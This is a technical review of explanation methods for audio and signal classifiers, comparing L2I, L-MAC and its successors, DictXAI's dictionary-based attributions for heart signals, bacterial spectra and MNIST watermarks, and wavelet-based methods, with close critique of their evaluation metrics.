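Parekh and colleagues measured fidelity by treating the classifier's output as the correct answer. On ESC-50, top-1 fidelity is the share of test clips for which the interpreter's highest-scoring class matches the classifier's choice, and top-5 fidelity is the share for which that choice is among the interpreter's five highest-scoring classes. The classifier itself labelled 82.5% of the clips correctly, slightly above the human accuracy of 81.3%.

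The researchers trained two other interpreters for comparison. FLINT, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, also uses the classifier's hidden layers, but its learned attributes make no sense when played as sound. VIBI treats the classifier as a black box. Parekh and colleagues later added the music collection.

| Interpreter | ESC-50, top 1 | ESC-50, top 5 | Street recordings | Music clips |
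|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2I, attention pooling | 65.7% | 88.2% | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| L2I, max pooling | 73.3% | 92.7% | 0.866 | 0.906 |
| FLINT | 73.5% | 93.4% | 0.816 | 0.907 |
| VIBI | 27.7% | 53.0% | 0.608 | 0.581 |

The street figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over labels, and the music figures are F1 scores. Both account for false alarms and misses, and equal 1 when the interpreter reproduces the classifier's labels perfectly.

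The interpreter's top class matches the classifier's on 65.7% of clips, far above the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 classes. On the remaining third or so, L2I still explains the classifier's choice, even though the interpreter ranks another class higher. Suppose the classifier outputs "dog", while the interpreter gives "dog" a logit of 3.6 and "rooster" 4.2. L2I plays the atoms that contributed most to the 3.6. They are the interpreter's best evidence for "dog", but whatever made the classifier choose "dog" over "rooster" is missing from the interpreter's sum or has too little weight in it. On about 12% of clips, the classifier's choice isn't among the interpreter's top five classes.

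A user can at least detect these cases by comparing the two outputs before listening, and be wary of the explanation when they differ.

Max pooling agreed with the classifier almost eight percentage points more often than attention pooling on ESC-50, but less often on the other two collections. The researchers used attention pooling for their main system, and the faithfulness results below are for that version.

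### What access to the hidden layers contributes

Parekh and colleagues attribute VIBI's low scores to its lack of access to the hidden layers. They also varied the input to their own interpreter, using one of the five train-test splits of ESC-50. The interpreter reached 34.5% top-1 fidelity with the raw input alone, 57.8% with the last of the classifier's six blocks, 61.5% with the last two and 65.5% with the last three. It reached 53.0% with the third block alone.

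This is a good practical reason to use late layers, but part of the resulting fidelity comes from the classifier's own features, and would be there even if the atoms had little to do with how the classifier works. An interpreter that starts from the raw input has to learn to recognise 50 kinds of sound by itself, and Parekh and colleagues point out that Ψ is a much simpler network than the classifier. An interpreter that starts from the last blocks receives features that are already close to the decision.

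### The cost of making the interpreter the classifier

In the by-design version, the interpreter makes the prediction, so disagreement is impossible. Parekh and colleagues compared the interpreter's accuracy with that of the unrestricted network and several interpretable alternatives.

| Classifier | ESC-50 accuracy | Street recordings | Music clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 82.5% | 0.601 | 0.831 |
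| L2I by design | 70.1% | 0.581 | 0.825 |
| Post-hoc L2I interpreter, used as a classifier | 65.4% | 0.567 | 0.825 |
| APNet | 63.6% | 0.422 | 0.563 |
| NMF with a dictionary tuned for the task | 46.7% | 0.431 | 0.699 |

Here the scores measure agreement with the true labels. The by-design version scores much lower on ESC-50 and slightly lower on the other two collections. On the music clips, retraining the hidden layers gave no improvement over the unmodified post-hoc interpreter.

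APNet, the main earlier method compared with L2I, bases its decision on how similar a recording is to a set of learned prototypes. The researchers gave APNet as many prototypes as L2I had atoms. L2I was clearly more accurate, but they acknowledge that its features also came from a larger network. The result therefore doesn't show that spectra are a better basis for a decision than prototypes.

The classifier in the last row computes ordinary NMF coefficients from the sound and applies a linear model to their averages over time. L2I's final steps are almost as simple, yet it gets 70.1% on ESC-50, compared with 46.7% for this classifier. Differences in the dictionaries and the pooling may account for some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from Ψ, whose coefficients seem to carry information about the class that the audible strength of an atom does not. A "bark" coefficient may therefore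 respond to more than barks, which was the concern raised earlier about the dog's collar.

### Removing the selected atoms

To test faithfulness, Parekh and colleagues remove the selected atoms' share of the spectrogram, turn the remainder back into sound and run the classifier on it. The score is how much the probability of the originally predicted class falls. They report the median over clips because removal can leave artifacts with unpredictable effects, and because scores can be negative for clips where the interpreter matches the classifier poorly.

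On ESC-50, the median fall in probability was 0.002 at a relevance threshold of 0.9, 0.004 at 0.7, 0.012 at 0.5, 0.040 at 0.3 and 0.113 at 0.1. Lower thresholds remove more of the sound. Removing the same average number of randomly chosen atoms lowered the probability by less than 0.0001. The researchers ran the test class by class on the street recordings, and later on the music clips, at a threshold of 0.1. The median fall was clearly positive for most classes, while random removal again had almost no effect.

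L2I's selection is therefore better than a random one, but the falls in probability are small. A fall of 0.113 would take a probability of 0.95 to about 0.84, which is still fairly high after removing every atom with more than a tenth of the top relevance. At the strictest threshold, 0.95 would become 0.948.

The fall in probability may be small for harmless reasons. Probabilities change little when the classifier is very confident. With two classes, for example, halving the logit from 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 98.2%. Atoms also overlap, so if three atoms have bark-like spectra and L2I selects one, the mask removes only that atom's share of each cell and the bark remains audible. Or the classifier may rely on something the selected atoms don't contain. The median fall in probability can't distinguish these cases, but measuring the change in the logit would at least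 avoid the first problem.

The random baseline is also easy to beat. In the extended paper, Parekh and colleagues specify that it draws only from atoms L2I did not select. The sparsity loss makes many coefficients close to zero, and removing an atom that is barely present changes little. L2I selects atoms partly because their coefficients are large, so removing them takes away more sound. A method that ignored the classifier and picked the loudest atoms might also beat this baseline. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of sound energy or compare L2I's ranking with a ranking by loudness.

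### What listeners thought

Parekh and colleagues ran a listening study with 15 people to compare L2I with SLIME, an older method that scores stretches of time and bands of frequency. Each participant heard 10 street recordings from a pool of 36, along with the classifier's predicted label and an explanation from each method. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that label.

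Listeners preferred L2I for music (p < 0.005), dogs (p < 0.05) and alert signals (p < 0.1), and SLIME for machinery impacts (p < 0.05). They had no clear preference for the remaining classes. The tests were one-sided in favour of whichever method listeners had rated higher, which makes the p-values too low. If they are doubled to compensate, only music is certain to stay below the usual limit of 0.05.

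This pattern matches what the researchers heard. L2I suppressed background noise well for alert signals, dogs and music. Engines, saws and machinery resemble traffic noise, and for these classes the quality of the explanations varied from clip to clip.

The study used only recordings in which the predicted sound was present and audible, so it did not test explanations of mistakes. Explanations that cleanly extract the labelled sound also score better on the study's question, so a faithful explanation, such as the alarm's single overtone, could score poorly.

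"Listen to Interpret" also tests L2I on ESC-50 clips mixed with a second sound or with white noise as loud as the clip. For a mix of a barking dog and a crying baby that the classifier labelled "dog", the explanation was almost entirely barking. When the classifier mistook a crying baby for a car horn, the explanation sounded like a car horn. A user would want this kind of insight, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how often L2I succeeds.

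### L-MAC trains on the removal test

L-MAC computes its mask M over the spectrogram X from the classifier's four deepest sets of feature maps. Paissan and colleagues train the mask network to minimize, over the training recordings,

−λ_in log f_y(M × X) + λ_out log f_y((1 − M) × X) + λ_s × (sum of all entries of M)

where y is the class the classifier chose for the full recording, f_y is the probability it gives that class, and M × X multiplies cell by cell. The first term is low if the classifier keeps its decision on the selected sound, and the second if it loses confidence on the rest. A mask that selected the whole recording would do well on both, so the third term penalises large masks. An optional fine-tuning stage improves the sound quality by keeping the selected part closer to the original.

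The researchers compared L-MAC with L2I on a different classifier, CNN14. They trained it on ESC-50 clips with added background noise, and it correctly classified 75% and 78% of the clips in the two test portions. Their faithfulness score is the average drop in the classifier's confidence when the explanation is removed, whereas Parekh and colleagues used the median. They also measured input fidelity, the share of clips for which the classifier assigns the same class to the explanation alone as to the full recording. This differs from fidelity in the earlier tables, which compared two models.

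| Test recordings | Faithfulness, L2I | Faithfulness, L-MAC | Input fidelity, L2I | Input fidelity, L-MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise, as in training | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Two clips mixed together | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Clips mixed with speech | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

L-MAC had the best score in every comparison in the table, by a wide margin on input fidelity. On the first kind of recording, even Grad-CAM, the heatmap method, did better than L2I, with scores of 0.17 and 0.33.

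For the clips mixed with speech, deleting the entire spectrogram gave a faithfulness score of 0.35, which is a useful reference for the other scores. L-MAC scored 0.33 with masks that covered 5% of the spectrogram on average, so those masks contained almost everything the classifier needed. L2I scored 0.15 with masks that covered 16%.

Paissan and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. An explanation that depends on the classifier should then change. L-MAC's masks changed, while Grad-CAM's stayed practically the same. They did not run this check on L2I, where it would be especially informative because the reconstruction loss ties L2I's coefficients to the sound regardless of what the classifier does.

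In their listening study, 15 people rated both methods from 0 to 100 and were told to consider audio quality too. On four recordings from the L2I website, where Parekh and colleagues had published the L2I explanations used in the study, L2I averaged 55.1 and L-MAC averaged 59.1, or up to 63.7 with fine-tuning. On five new mixtures, L2I averaged 50.8 and L-MAC averaged 64.0, or up to 67.2 with fine-tuning.

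### How fair the comparison is

L-MAC is trained on nearly the same quantities that the tests measure. The first term of its training objective raises input fidelity and the second raises faithfulness, while L2I never runs the classifier on altered sound during training. L-MAC's better scores are therefore unsurprising. They still have some value, because the test recordings were new to both methods and finding the sound that sustains a decision is a reasonable goal. But a network trained to make the classifier respond can also learn masks that exploit the classifier's quirks. On ESC-50 clips with added white noise, the classifier was more confident when given L-MAC's explanation than when given the full recording in 84% of cases. The mask could produce this effect by removing noise or by having a shape that happens to resemble the class.

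These tests also used a modified L2I. Paissan and colleagues adapted the SpeechBrain version, which two of them had written, to a new classifier and to noisy recordings. Parekh and colleagues had found that noisy collections need special treatment when learning the dictionary, so L2I's results here may depend heavily on how well the adaptation handled noise. The listening study provides some evidence for this. Without fine-tuning, L-MAC led the original L2I explanations by 4 points and the adapted ones by 13, although the recordings also differed.

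The choice of thresholds may also have mattered. Paissan and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and L2I's faithfulness rose with each lower threshold, from 0.01 at 0.8 to 0.11 at 0.2. They didn't try 0.1, where Parekh and colleagues had measured by far the largest effect.

I would not expect any of this to reverse the ranking on these scores, given the size of the gaps.

 The scores do leave out what L2I was built to provide, because they treat its explanation as one more mask.

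A mask marks the cells that mattered in one recording, but it doesn't group them into patterns or show whether the same pattern mattered in other recordings. With L2I, a user can look up every clip in which atom 17 had high relevance for "dog", listen to that atom, and find that the classifier relies on a jingling collar. With L-MAC, the user would have to notice the jingle across many separate filtered recordings. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) makes a similar criticism of audio explanations in general, that most identify important regions or features of the input but do not explain in human terms what the network's internal representations encode. None of the scores above rewards L2I for identifying recurring patterns or measures whether it identifies the right ones.

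### Later versions of L-MAC

*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the spectrogram mask with a network designed for source separation, which produces the explanation directly as a waveform. On the noisy ESC-50 clips, LMAC-TD scored 0.42 for faithfulness and up to 0.91 for input fidelity, against L-MAC's 0.20 and 0.42. In a study with 19 listeners, its two main settings received higher ratings than both L-MAC and L2I.

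The advance over L-MAC may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. On mixtures of two clips, the same setting scored 0.41 and 0.87, only slightly above L-MAC's 0.39 and 0.81. The older methods' scores on the noisy clips, which match those in the L-MAC paper, are also suspiciously low. Most of these methods scored about half as high on noisy clips as on mixtures, even for complexity, which measures how widely an explanation spreads over the spectrogram (5.50 against 10.99 for L2I, and 4.71 against 9.61 for L-MAC). An averaging error would produce this pattern. Correcting such an error would leave L-MAC ahead of L2I but remove most of LMAC-TD's lead over L-MAC.

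One variant of LMAC-TD received only the sound as input, with no hidden activations from the classifier, and learned from the classifier's outputs during training. It still scored 0.42 for faithfulness and 0.86 for input fidelity on the noisy clips. Access to hidden layers made a large difference to L2I's fidelity, but it is apparently not essential when the training loss is based directly on the classifier's outputs.

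*Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) extended L-MAC to classifiers without a fixed list of classes. The classifier it studied, CLAP, compares a recording with written descriptions and picks the closest. The mask network therefore receives the description as well as the hidden activations, and learns masks that preserve the similarity between the recording and the description. Given a recording of a cat and the description "glass breaking", it correctly returned an empty mask, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, highlighted the same regions as it did for "cat".

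Their results also show a weakness in the faithfulness score. On clean ESC-50 clips, with masks on the full spectrogram, every method scored 0.78 or 0.79. SmoothGrad's masks had an average value of 0.0001, so they removed almost nothing, but the probability fell as far as it did for methods that removed 10% or more. Some step in processing the sound probably disturbed the classifier by itself, since the content of the masks can hardly have caused the fall. The methods still differed in input fidelity, which was 0.90 for the new method, 0.84 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.47 for SmoothGrad.

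### Comparisons from 2026

A test by an outside group produced a different ranking. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) took recordings of healthy and unhealthy chickens and added high-frequency noise to all the recordings of unhealthy ones, which gave classifiers an easy shortcut. They compared L2I with LMAC-TD, audioLIME and CoughLIME, a relative of audioLIME developed for coughs.

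Removing the explanation reduced confidence by 0.92 for audioLIME, 0.91 for LMAC-TD, 0.56 for L2I and 0.15 for CoughLIME. Keeping only the explanation gave the predicted class a probability of 0.36 for audioLIME, 0.15 for L2I, 0.12 for CoughLIME and 0.07 for LMAC-TD. AudioLIME, from 2020, came first on both tests, while L2I trailed LMAC-TD on the first and beat it on the second. LMAC-TD's 0.07 is hard to reconcile with the input fidelity of 0.91 that its developers measured on ESC-50, even allowing for the difference between the two scores. Results on one classifier and dataset evidently don't transfer to another.

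Madabushi and colleagues add a reliability score, which is high when several classifiers rely on the same brief sounds and low when they rely on a steady hum. L2I had the lowest average, 0.35, but the scores varied so much between recordings that the ranking of the methods means little. A faithful explanation can also score low, because it has to include the planted noise if the classifier has learned to use it.

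No shared benchmark ranks the methods. L-MAC and its successors lead on ESC-50 in tests run by their own developers, but the results on the chicken recordings don't confirm that lead. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that audio studies still rely mainly on looking at heatmaps, and that different methods often highlight different regions for the same model. Researchers can also test explanations on recordings built to have known contents. *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (2026) does this with artificial soundscapes of overlapping events, and finds that a heatmap method recovers meaningful information about when each event occurs. With known timings, researchers can catch an explanation that points to the wrong event, but they can't tell which part of the right event the classifier used.

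## DictXAI: explaining heart signals, mass spectra and digits with atoms of the input

DictXAI, a post-hoc method that Schnake and colleagues published in October 2026, writes the input as a sum of atoms, gives that sum to the original classifier, and divides the classifier's output among the atoms. L2I, in contrast, explains an audio classifier through a second network that imitates it, so its relevance scores are exact only for the imitation. In DictXAI, the code depends only on the input, so two classifiers that receive the same recording share one code, and their explanations can differ only in the relevance scores. The user supplies the dictionary, which can contain learned patterns, mathematical curves or laboratory measurements.

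### Rebuilding the input exactly

DictXAI first applies ordinary sparse coding to the input x, using the objective from the first section with its penalty λ on the size of the coefficients. It solves this problem separately for each input. A trained encoder network would be faster, but it could fail on inputs unlike its training data.

The weighted sum of atoms rarely equals x, and the classifier might decide differently on the approximation. The second step therefore adds one more atom, d₀, which exists only for this input and contains whatever the others leave out:

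d₀ = x − (α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K), with α₀ = 1

Now f(x) = f(α₀d₀ + α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K) exactly, even if the dictionary is poor. The third step, attribution, divides f(x) among the atoms.

Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020) used the core of this construction before DictXAI, in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*. They placed a dictionary of facial patterns in front of a network that recognised expressions. They kept the reconstruction error as a fixed bias, so the network still received the original photograph, and then traced relevance back to the atoms. DictXAI instead treats the error as an atom with its own score, and works with a wider range of dictionaries.

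### Three rules for dividing the output

The simplest rule is the removal score from the first section, R_j = f(x) − f(x − α_j d_j). These scores don't always add up to the output. In the earlier bark-and-echo example, where the output was the product of the coefficients 2 and 3, they added up to twice the output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoids this double counting. It starts from a baseline, usually an input of zeros, moves gradually to the actual input, and adds up the effect of each part along the way. In DictXAI, all coefficients grow together from zero to their final values:

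R_j = α_j × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂α_j at the coefficients tα) dt

In the product example, the derivative for the first atom at stage t is 3t, so its score is 2 × 3 × ½ = 3. The second atom also scores 3, and the two add up to 6.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its relevance on to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has relevance 6 and received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get 4 and 2. At the input, every number x_i has a relevance R_i. DictXAI takes one further step back, from the numbers to the atoms:

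R_j = Σ_i (α_j d_ij / x_i) R_i

where d_ij is entry i of atom j. An atom that supplied 80% of one frequency band gets 80% of that band's relevance.

The four-band sound from the first section, (2, 2, 0.5, 0.6), can illustrate all three rules. Its code was 2 for the rumble and 0.55 for the hiss. Suppose a linear classifier weights the bands by (1, 1, −20, 20), so the logit is 2 + 2 − 10 + 12 = 6.

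| Part of the sound | Values in the four bands | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Rumble | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Hiss | 0, 0, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 |
| Residual atom | 0, 0, −0.05, 0.05 | 2 |

Under LRP, the hiss gets (0.55/0.5) × (−10) + (0.55/0.6) × 12 = −11 + 11 = 0. The other two rules give the same numbers because the classifier is linear, but the three rules can give different numbers for a deep network.

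In every band, the atoms and the residual sum to x_i, so their shares sum to 1 and the step distributes all the relevance that reaches the input. The LRP scores therefore sum to f(x), provided LRP lost no relevance inside the network. With integrated gradients, the scores sum to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, which equals f(x) only if the baseline's output is zero.

The shares can become very large when the atoms' contributions nearly cancel. If two atoms contribute 5 and −4.9 to a band whose value is 0.1, their shares are 50 and −49, so a modest relevance is split into two much larger ones of opposite sign. Schnake and colleagues recommend merging the dictionary with the classifier's first layer, where a more stable version of LRP can be used.

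They also count the correct total as part of faithfulness, which is too generous, because a rule that gave every atom an equal share of f(x) would have the correct total and explain nothing. Integrated gradients also produces scores with the correct total, but in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), it did poorly at finding the pixels that mattered in small photographs.

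### How much can fall on the residual

In the four-band example, the residual holds 0.06% of the sound's energy but contributes a third of the logit. A user would learn that the rumble contributed 4, the hiss contributed nothing, and 2 came from something the dictionary does not represent. This quantifies the faint-whistle problem from the first section. A method that drops the residual would hide the problem, whereas DictXAI can warn the user that the dictionary lacks something the classifier relies on.

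The sparsity penalty adds to the residual d₀ even when the dictionary is good. It shrinks the coefficients, and whatever this removes from an atom's contribution goes into d₀, along with the relevance of that part.

Schnake and colleagues give no figures for the residual's relevance in any of their experiments. This is the most important omission in the paper, because the correct total is reassuring only if the named atoms receive most of it. The method already produces this number, so reporting it would take no extra work.

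### Learned, calculated and measured atoms

Learned atoms fit the data best. For MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the researchers learned 800 atoms, most of which look like short pieces of pen stroke. The mean squared error on 1,000 test images was 0.017. However, learned atoms have no descriptions, so someone has to look at each one and decide what it represents. Learning also takes plenty of data, since a dictionary learned from few examples may fit their peculiarities.

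A formula can define the atoms instead. Gabor filters are small patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges, and each has a known angle, size and position. The researchers combined 20 angles, 20 sizes and 25 positions and added one uniform atom, for a total of 10,001. Because the atoms lie on a grid, a user can plot relevance against angle and position and see, for example, that a classifier relies on slanted strokes near the top. The fit was worse, with an error of 0.032, almost twice as high despite over 12 times as many atoms.

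These errors imply different shares of the image for the residual atom, depending on the pixel scale. MNIST pixels have a variance of about 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the residual would hold roughly 18% of the variance with the learned atoms and 34% with the Gabor atoms. On the scale from 0 to 2 used to train the learned dictionary, it would hold about 4% and 8%, respectively.

The third option is to measure the atoms in a laboratory, which suits signals that are mixtures of known substances. Each atom has an unambiguous meaning, but anything missing from the dictionary, such as a contaminant, ends up in the residual or distorts the coefficients of the other atoms. A dictionary can also combine measured or calculated atoms with a few learned ones that represent the rest of the signal.

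### A heart-signal classifier that fails under noise

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity. Each beat produces a sharp spike, the QRS complex, when the main pumping chambers activate. A wide complex can indicate heart disease. Schnake and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish narrow complexes (85 milliseconds or less) from wide ones (105 or more), excluding those in between. They used 104,212 ten-second, single-lead recordings, and the network reached 95.03% accuracy on the test set.

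Pixel-style explanations suit this task poorly because a single point on a curve has no width, whereas a dictionary atom does. Ordinary LRP highlighted the tall parts of the signal, including the QRS complex. The dictionary contains 250,000 short oscillating waves for the QRS complex, which vary in position, width, sharpness and phase, and 50,000 smooth bumps for the slower waves before and after it. For speed, the researchers replaced the penalized objective with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and stops here at 150 per recording.

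They then averaged the relevance over 200 recordings per class and plotted it against atom width. The network appeared to detect wide complexes and to classify a recording as "narrow" when it detected none, whether or not it detected a narrow one. If so, noise that obscured the complexes should shift its classifications towards "narrow". The researchers added random noise to the recordings, and moderate amounts had this effect. A noisy recording could therefore produce a false all-clear for a patient with a wide complex.

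This is the best evidence in the paper that the explanations are useful, because the explanation came before the test and the test could have contradicted it. But it is only one prediction about one network, and a guess would have been right half the time because the output could only rise or fall. The trend also reversed under extreme noise, which the explanation did not predict. A more specific test would change only the width of the complexes.

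The grid of atoms is also coarse, with only 50 positions. If they are evenly spaced over ten seconds, they lie about 200 milliseconds apart, more than twice the duration of a narrow complex. Many beats would then have no atom of the right width in the right place, so the code would have to represent them with badly fitting atoms or leave them in the residual. Averaging over 200 recordings may smooth out these errors, but they make the explanation of a single recording less trustworthy.

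### Species as atoms in mass spectra

The second application is mass spectrometry of bacteria, which produces a curve of peaks that differs between species. Laboratories usually process the curve before analysing it, and it is hard to tell whether the processing keeps the biological information. The researchers grew 23 bacterial isolates separately and measured each 48 times, which gave 1,104 reference atoms. They used these atoms to explain why two mixed cultures looked similar.

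There is no trained classifier here. The output is a similarity score, the sum of products of matching entries in the two processed spectra. If the processing Φ is linear, the score splits into one term for every pair of atoms, plus terms for the residuals:

similarity = Σ_j Σ_k α_j β_k (Φ(d_j)·Φ(d_k)) + …

where α is the code of one mixture and β that of the other. Suppose the first mixture has 2 units of species A and 1 of B, and the second has 3 of A and 1 of C. Let a species match itself with a score of 1, and different species match with 0.5 because their spectra share a background. The similarity is then 6 from the shared species and 3 from pairs that have nothing to do with each other. A filter that cut the background match to 0.05 would reduce those 3 units to 0.3.

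The real spectra behaved similarly. Without filtering, the relevance was spread over many pairs, including species absent from the mixtures. After a band-pass filter, which removes both the slow background and the fastest fluctuations, almost all of the relevance connected species that were in both cultures. The result is easy to interpret, but the published comparison shows only one pair of mixtures. It doesn't report how often the graph identifies the wrong species over many pairs, which someone choosing a filter this way would need to know.

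### Removing a watermark from the training data

In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether atoms can help repair a classifier that relies on a shortcut. They added a watermark to every image of a six in a 5,000-image sample of MNIST, so a network could recognise sixes from the watermark alone. One version used a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, another a dotted line in varying places, and the third a small signature in the bottom right corner. For each version, they trained five copies of a small convolutional network from different random starting points, or seeds.

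They learned 400 atoms from the watermarked images. For each atom, they calculated which pixels its relevance came from and measured how much those pixels overlapped with the watermark. They subtracted the most overlapping atoms from the images, retrained the networks on the edited images, and tested them on images where the watermark appeared equally often on all digits. A network that still relied on the watermark would mistake other digits for sixes.

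This adapts ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018). Because the feature to be removed is harmful here, removing what a good explanation identifies should raise accuracy instead of lowering it. The table gives the amount removed at each method's best accuracy, and compares DictXAI with networks retrained on images that never had a watermark.

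| Watermark | DictXAI, atoms removed | LRP, pixels removed | DictXAI's gap to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

DictXAI had the highest accuracy on all three watermarks. Removing about 4 of the 400 atoms erased all but a faint trace of the signature. Removing pixels left grey patches with sharp edges, and removing waves or wavelets distorted the whole image. That difference may explain part of the result, since a retrained network can learn from whatever the removal leaves behind. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a related flaw in the usual form of ROAR, which consistently gives better scores to blurry explanations. A method's score can therefore depend on the shape of what it removes as well as on whether it found the right features.

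### What the watermark test leaves open

The researchers gave every method an oracle mask, a map of the watermark's pixels, as a stand-in for a person who inspects the atoms and recognises the artifact. The experiment therefore tests whether a dictionary can separate a known watermark from the digits, not whether a user would discover an unknown one. It also lacks an obvious control, which is to choose atoms by their overlap with the mask and ignore the classifier. If that worked equally well, the dictionary alone would explain the result and the relevance scores would have added nothing.

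The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers report the best point on each accuracy curve, which they chose using the test images. Someone repairing a real classifier could not do this. Only 500 of the 5,000 images were used for testing, so each one accounts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of the retraining. In the main text, new networks are trained from scratch on the cleaned training images, but in the supplement, the old networks are fine-tuned for ten rounds on a cleaned version of the watermarked test set. If both test sets contain the same digits, as the description suggests, the networks would have been tested on digits already used to fine-tune them. This would inflate the scores of all the methods and the clean-data reference alike, so DictXAI's lead could survive, but near-zero gaps would mean less. Fine-tuning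 would also not test the paper's claim that cleaning the data keeps newly trained models from learning the shortcut.

With 400 atoms for 784 pixels, the dictionary is not overcomplete. Schnake and colleagues present overcompleteness as a central advantage of their approach, but they did not use it in their only experiment that compares the approach numerically with other methods.

### When a small change moves the relevance to another atom

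Large dictionaries contain near-duplicates, which can make explanations unstable. For example, with the atoms (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), scaled to length 1, and λ = 0.1, an input equal to the first atom has the code (0.9, 0), and an input equal to the second has (0, 0.9). The inputs differ by only 2%, but all the relevance moves from one atom to the other. This does little harm if the atoms are two heart waves of almost equal width, but it changes the meaning of the explanation if their labels matter, for instance because they fall on either side of a clinical threshold.

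The paper's Proposition 1 is a stability guarantee. If the classifier's gradient never changes by more than L times the change in the input, then the derivative of the output with respect to α_j never changes by more than L‖d_j‖ times the change in the input. This is because, with the residual held fixed, the derivative equals d_j·∇f(x), and the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths.

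This guarantee has two limits. First, the condition on the gradient fails for networks with ReLUs, which both neural networks in the experiments use. The gradient jumps when a ReLU switches on, and no finite L can bound that jump. Second, the proposition covers only the derivative, but an atom's relevance usually also depends on its coefficient, and the coefficients are what swap in the example above.

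For the coefficients, Schnake and colleagues appeal to a condition called general position. It says, roughly, that atoms must not crowd together in a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that sparse coding then has exactly one solution, and that atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the condition with probability one. A regular grid offers no such assurance, and the heart-signal dictionary violates the condition. By its formula, waves that differ only in phase are all mixtures of the same two waves, so each set of ten lies in one plane, where general position allows three. (That experiment used matching pursuit, to which the theorem doesn't apply anyway.)

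Even a unique code can be very sensitive to changes in the input. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) proves that if the input changes by ν, the code changes by at most ν/√(1 − η), where η measures how far small groups of atoms are from being at right angles. At right angles, η is 0 and the code changes no more than the input. For the two near-duplicates above, η is about 0.9998, so the code can change by up to 71 times as much as the input, and in the example it changes by 64 times as much. The bound requires a gap, meaning that the unused atoms must be far enough from entering the code. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) uses a similar gap to show that unused atoms stay unused after a small change to the dictionary.

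*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that this type of sparse regression has no useful worst-case guarantee against a change in one observation, and attributes the problem to sparsity in general. So short explanations come with some instability. Adding up the relevance of similar atoms should reduce it. In the bacterial dictionary, it hardly matters which of a species' 48 measurements the code selects if the user looks at the total relevance for the species.

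### Fixed waves and wavelets

Fixed mathematical transforms avoid much of this trouble. In an orthogonal basis, the atoms are at right angles to each other, and there are as many atoms as the data has dimensions. Each input therefore has only one code, which reconstructs it with no residual, and any change in the input changes the code by the same amount. However, the atoms may not mean anything to the user.

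Many signals are easier to interpret by their frequencies than by their individual time points. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) presents DFT-LRP, which converts a signal into frequencies and back again before it enters the classifier. The two conversions cancel, so the output stays the same, but LRP can assign relevance to the frequencies. The researchers tested the method on artificial signals whose labels depended on four known frequencies. Those four received 94% of the positive relevance, or 80% when the signals were noisy.

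DFT-LRP also exposed a shortcut in a heart-signal classifier with 95.3% accuracy. For 44.3% of the test beats, the most relevant component was frequency zero, the average height of the signal, which a cardiologist would not use. The same team used DFT-LRP to compare two networks that identified a speaker's sex, one from waveforms and the other from frequencies. The correlation between their relevance scores was only 0.43, so the networks had learned different strategies. DictXAI's developers say such comparisons are a main benefit of input atoms, but none of their three experiments compares two trained networks.

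A pure frequency has no position, which is a serious drawback for images. Wavelets are short wave patterns that have both a size and a position. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) applies gradient methods to wavelet coefficients, an approach called the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM). On ImageNet photographs, the integrated-gradients version of WAM scored 0.447 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.049 for deletion (lower is better). The best scores from other methods were 0.364 for insertion and 0.113 for deletion.

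On ESC-50 sounds, WAM was clearly better at insertion, with up to 0.449 against 0.274, but much worse at deletion, with 0.252 at best against 0.047 for ordinary integrated gradients. Kasmi and colleagues also acknowledge that picking out the top coefficients doesn't produce explanations fit for listening, as L2I was designed to do. Schnake and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion scores compare methods fairly only if the methods remove the same kind of thing, since a wavelet and a pixel are not equal amounts of image.

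*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents CartoonX, which searches for a small set of wavelets that preserves the classifier's output when noise replaces all the others. This produces a simplified image with irrelevant regions blurred. When a network labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", the simplified image looked like a man holding a baby, which suggests a reason for the mistake. The search took 45 seconds per image, compared with half a second for integrated gradients. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) presents a successor, ShearletX, which uses atoms that also have a direction, to represent edges better.

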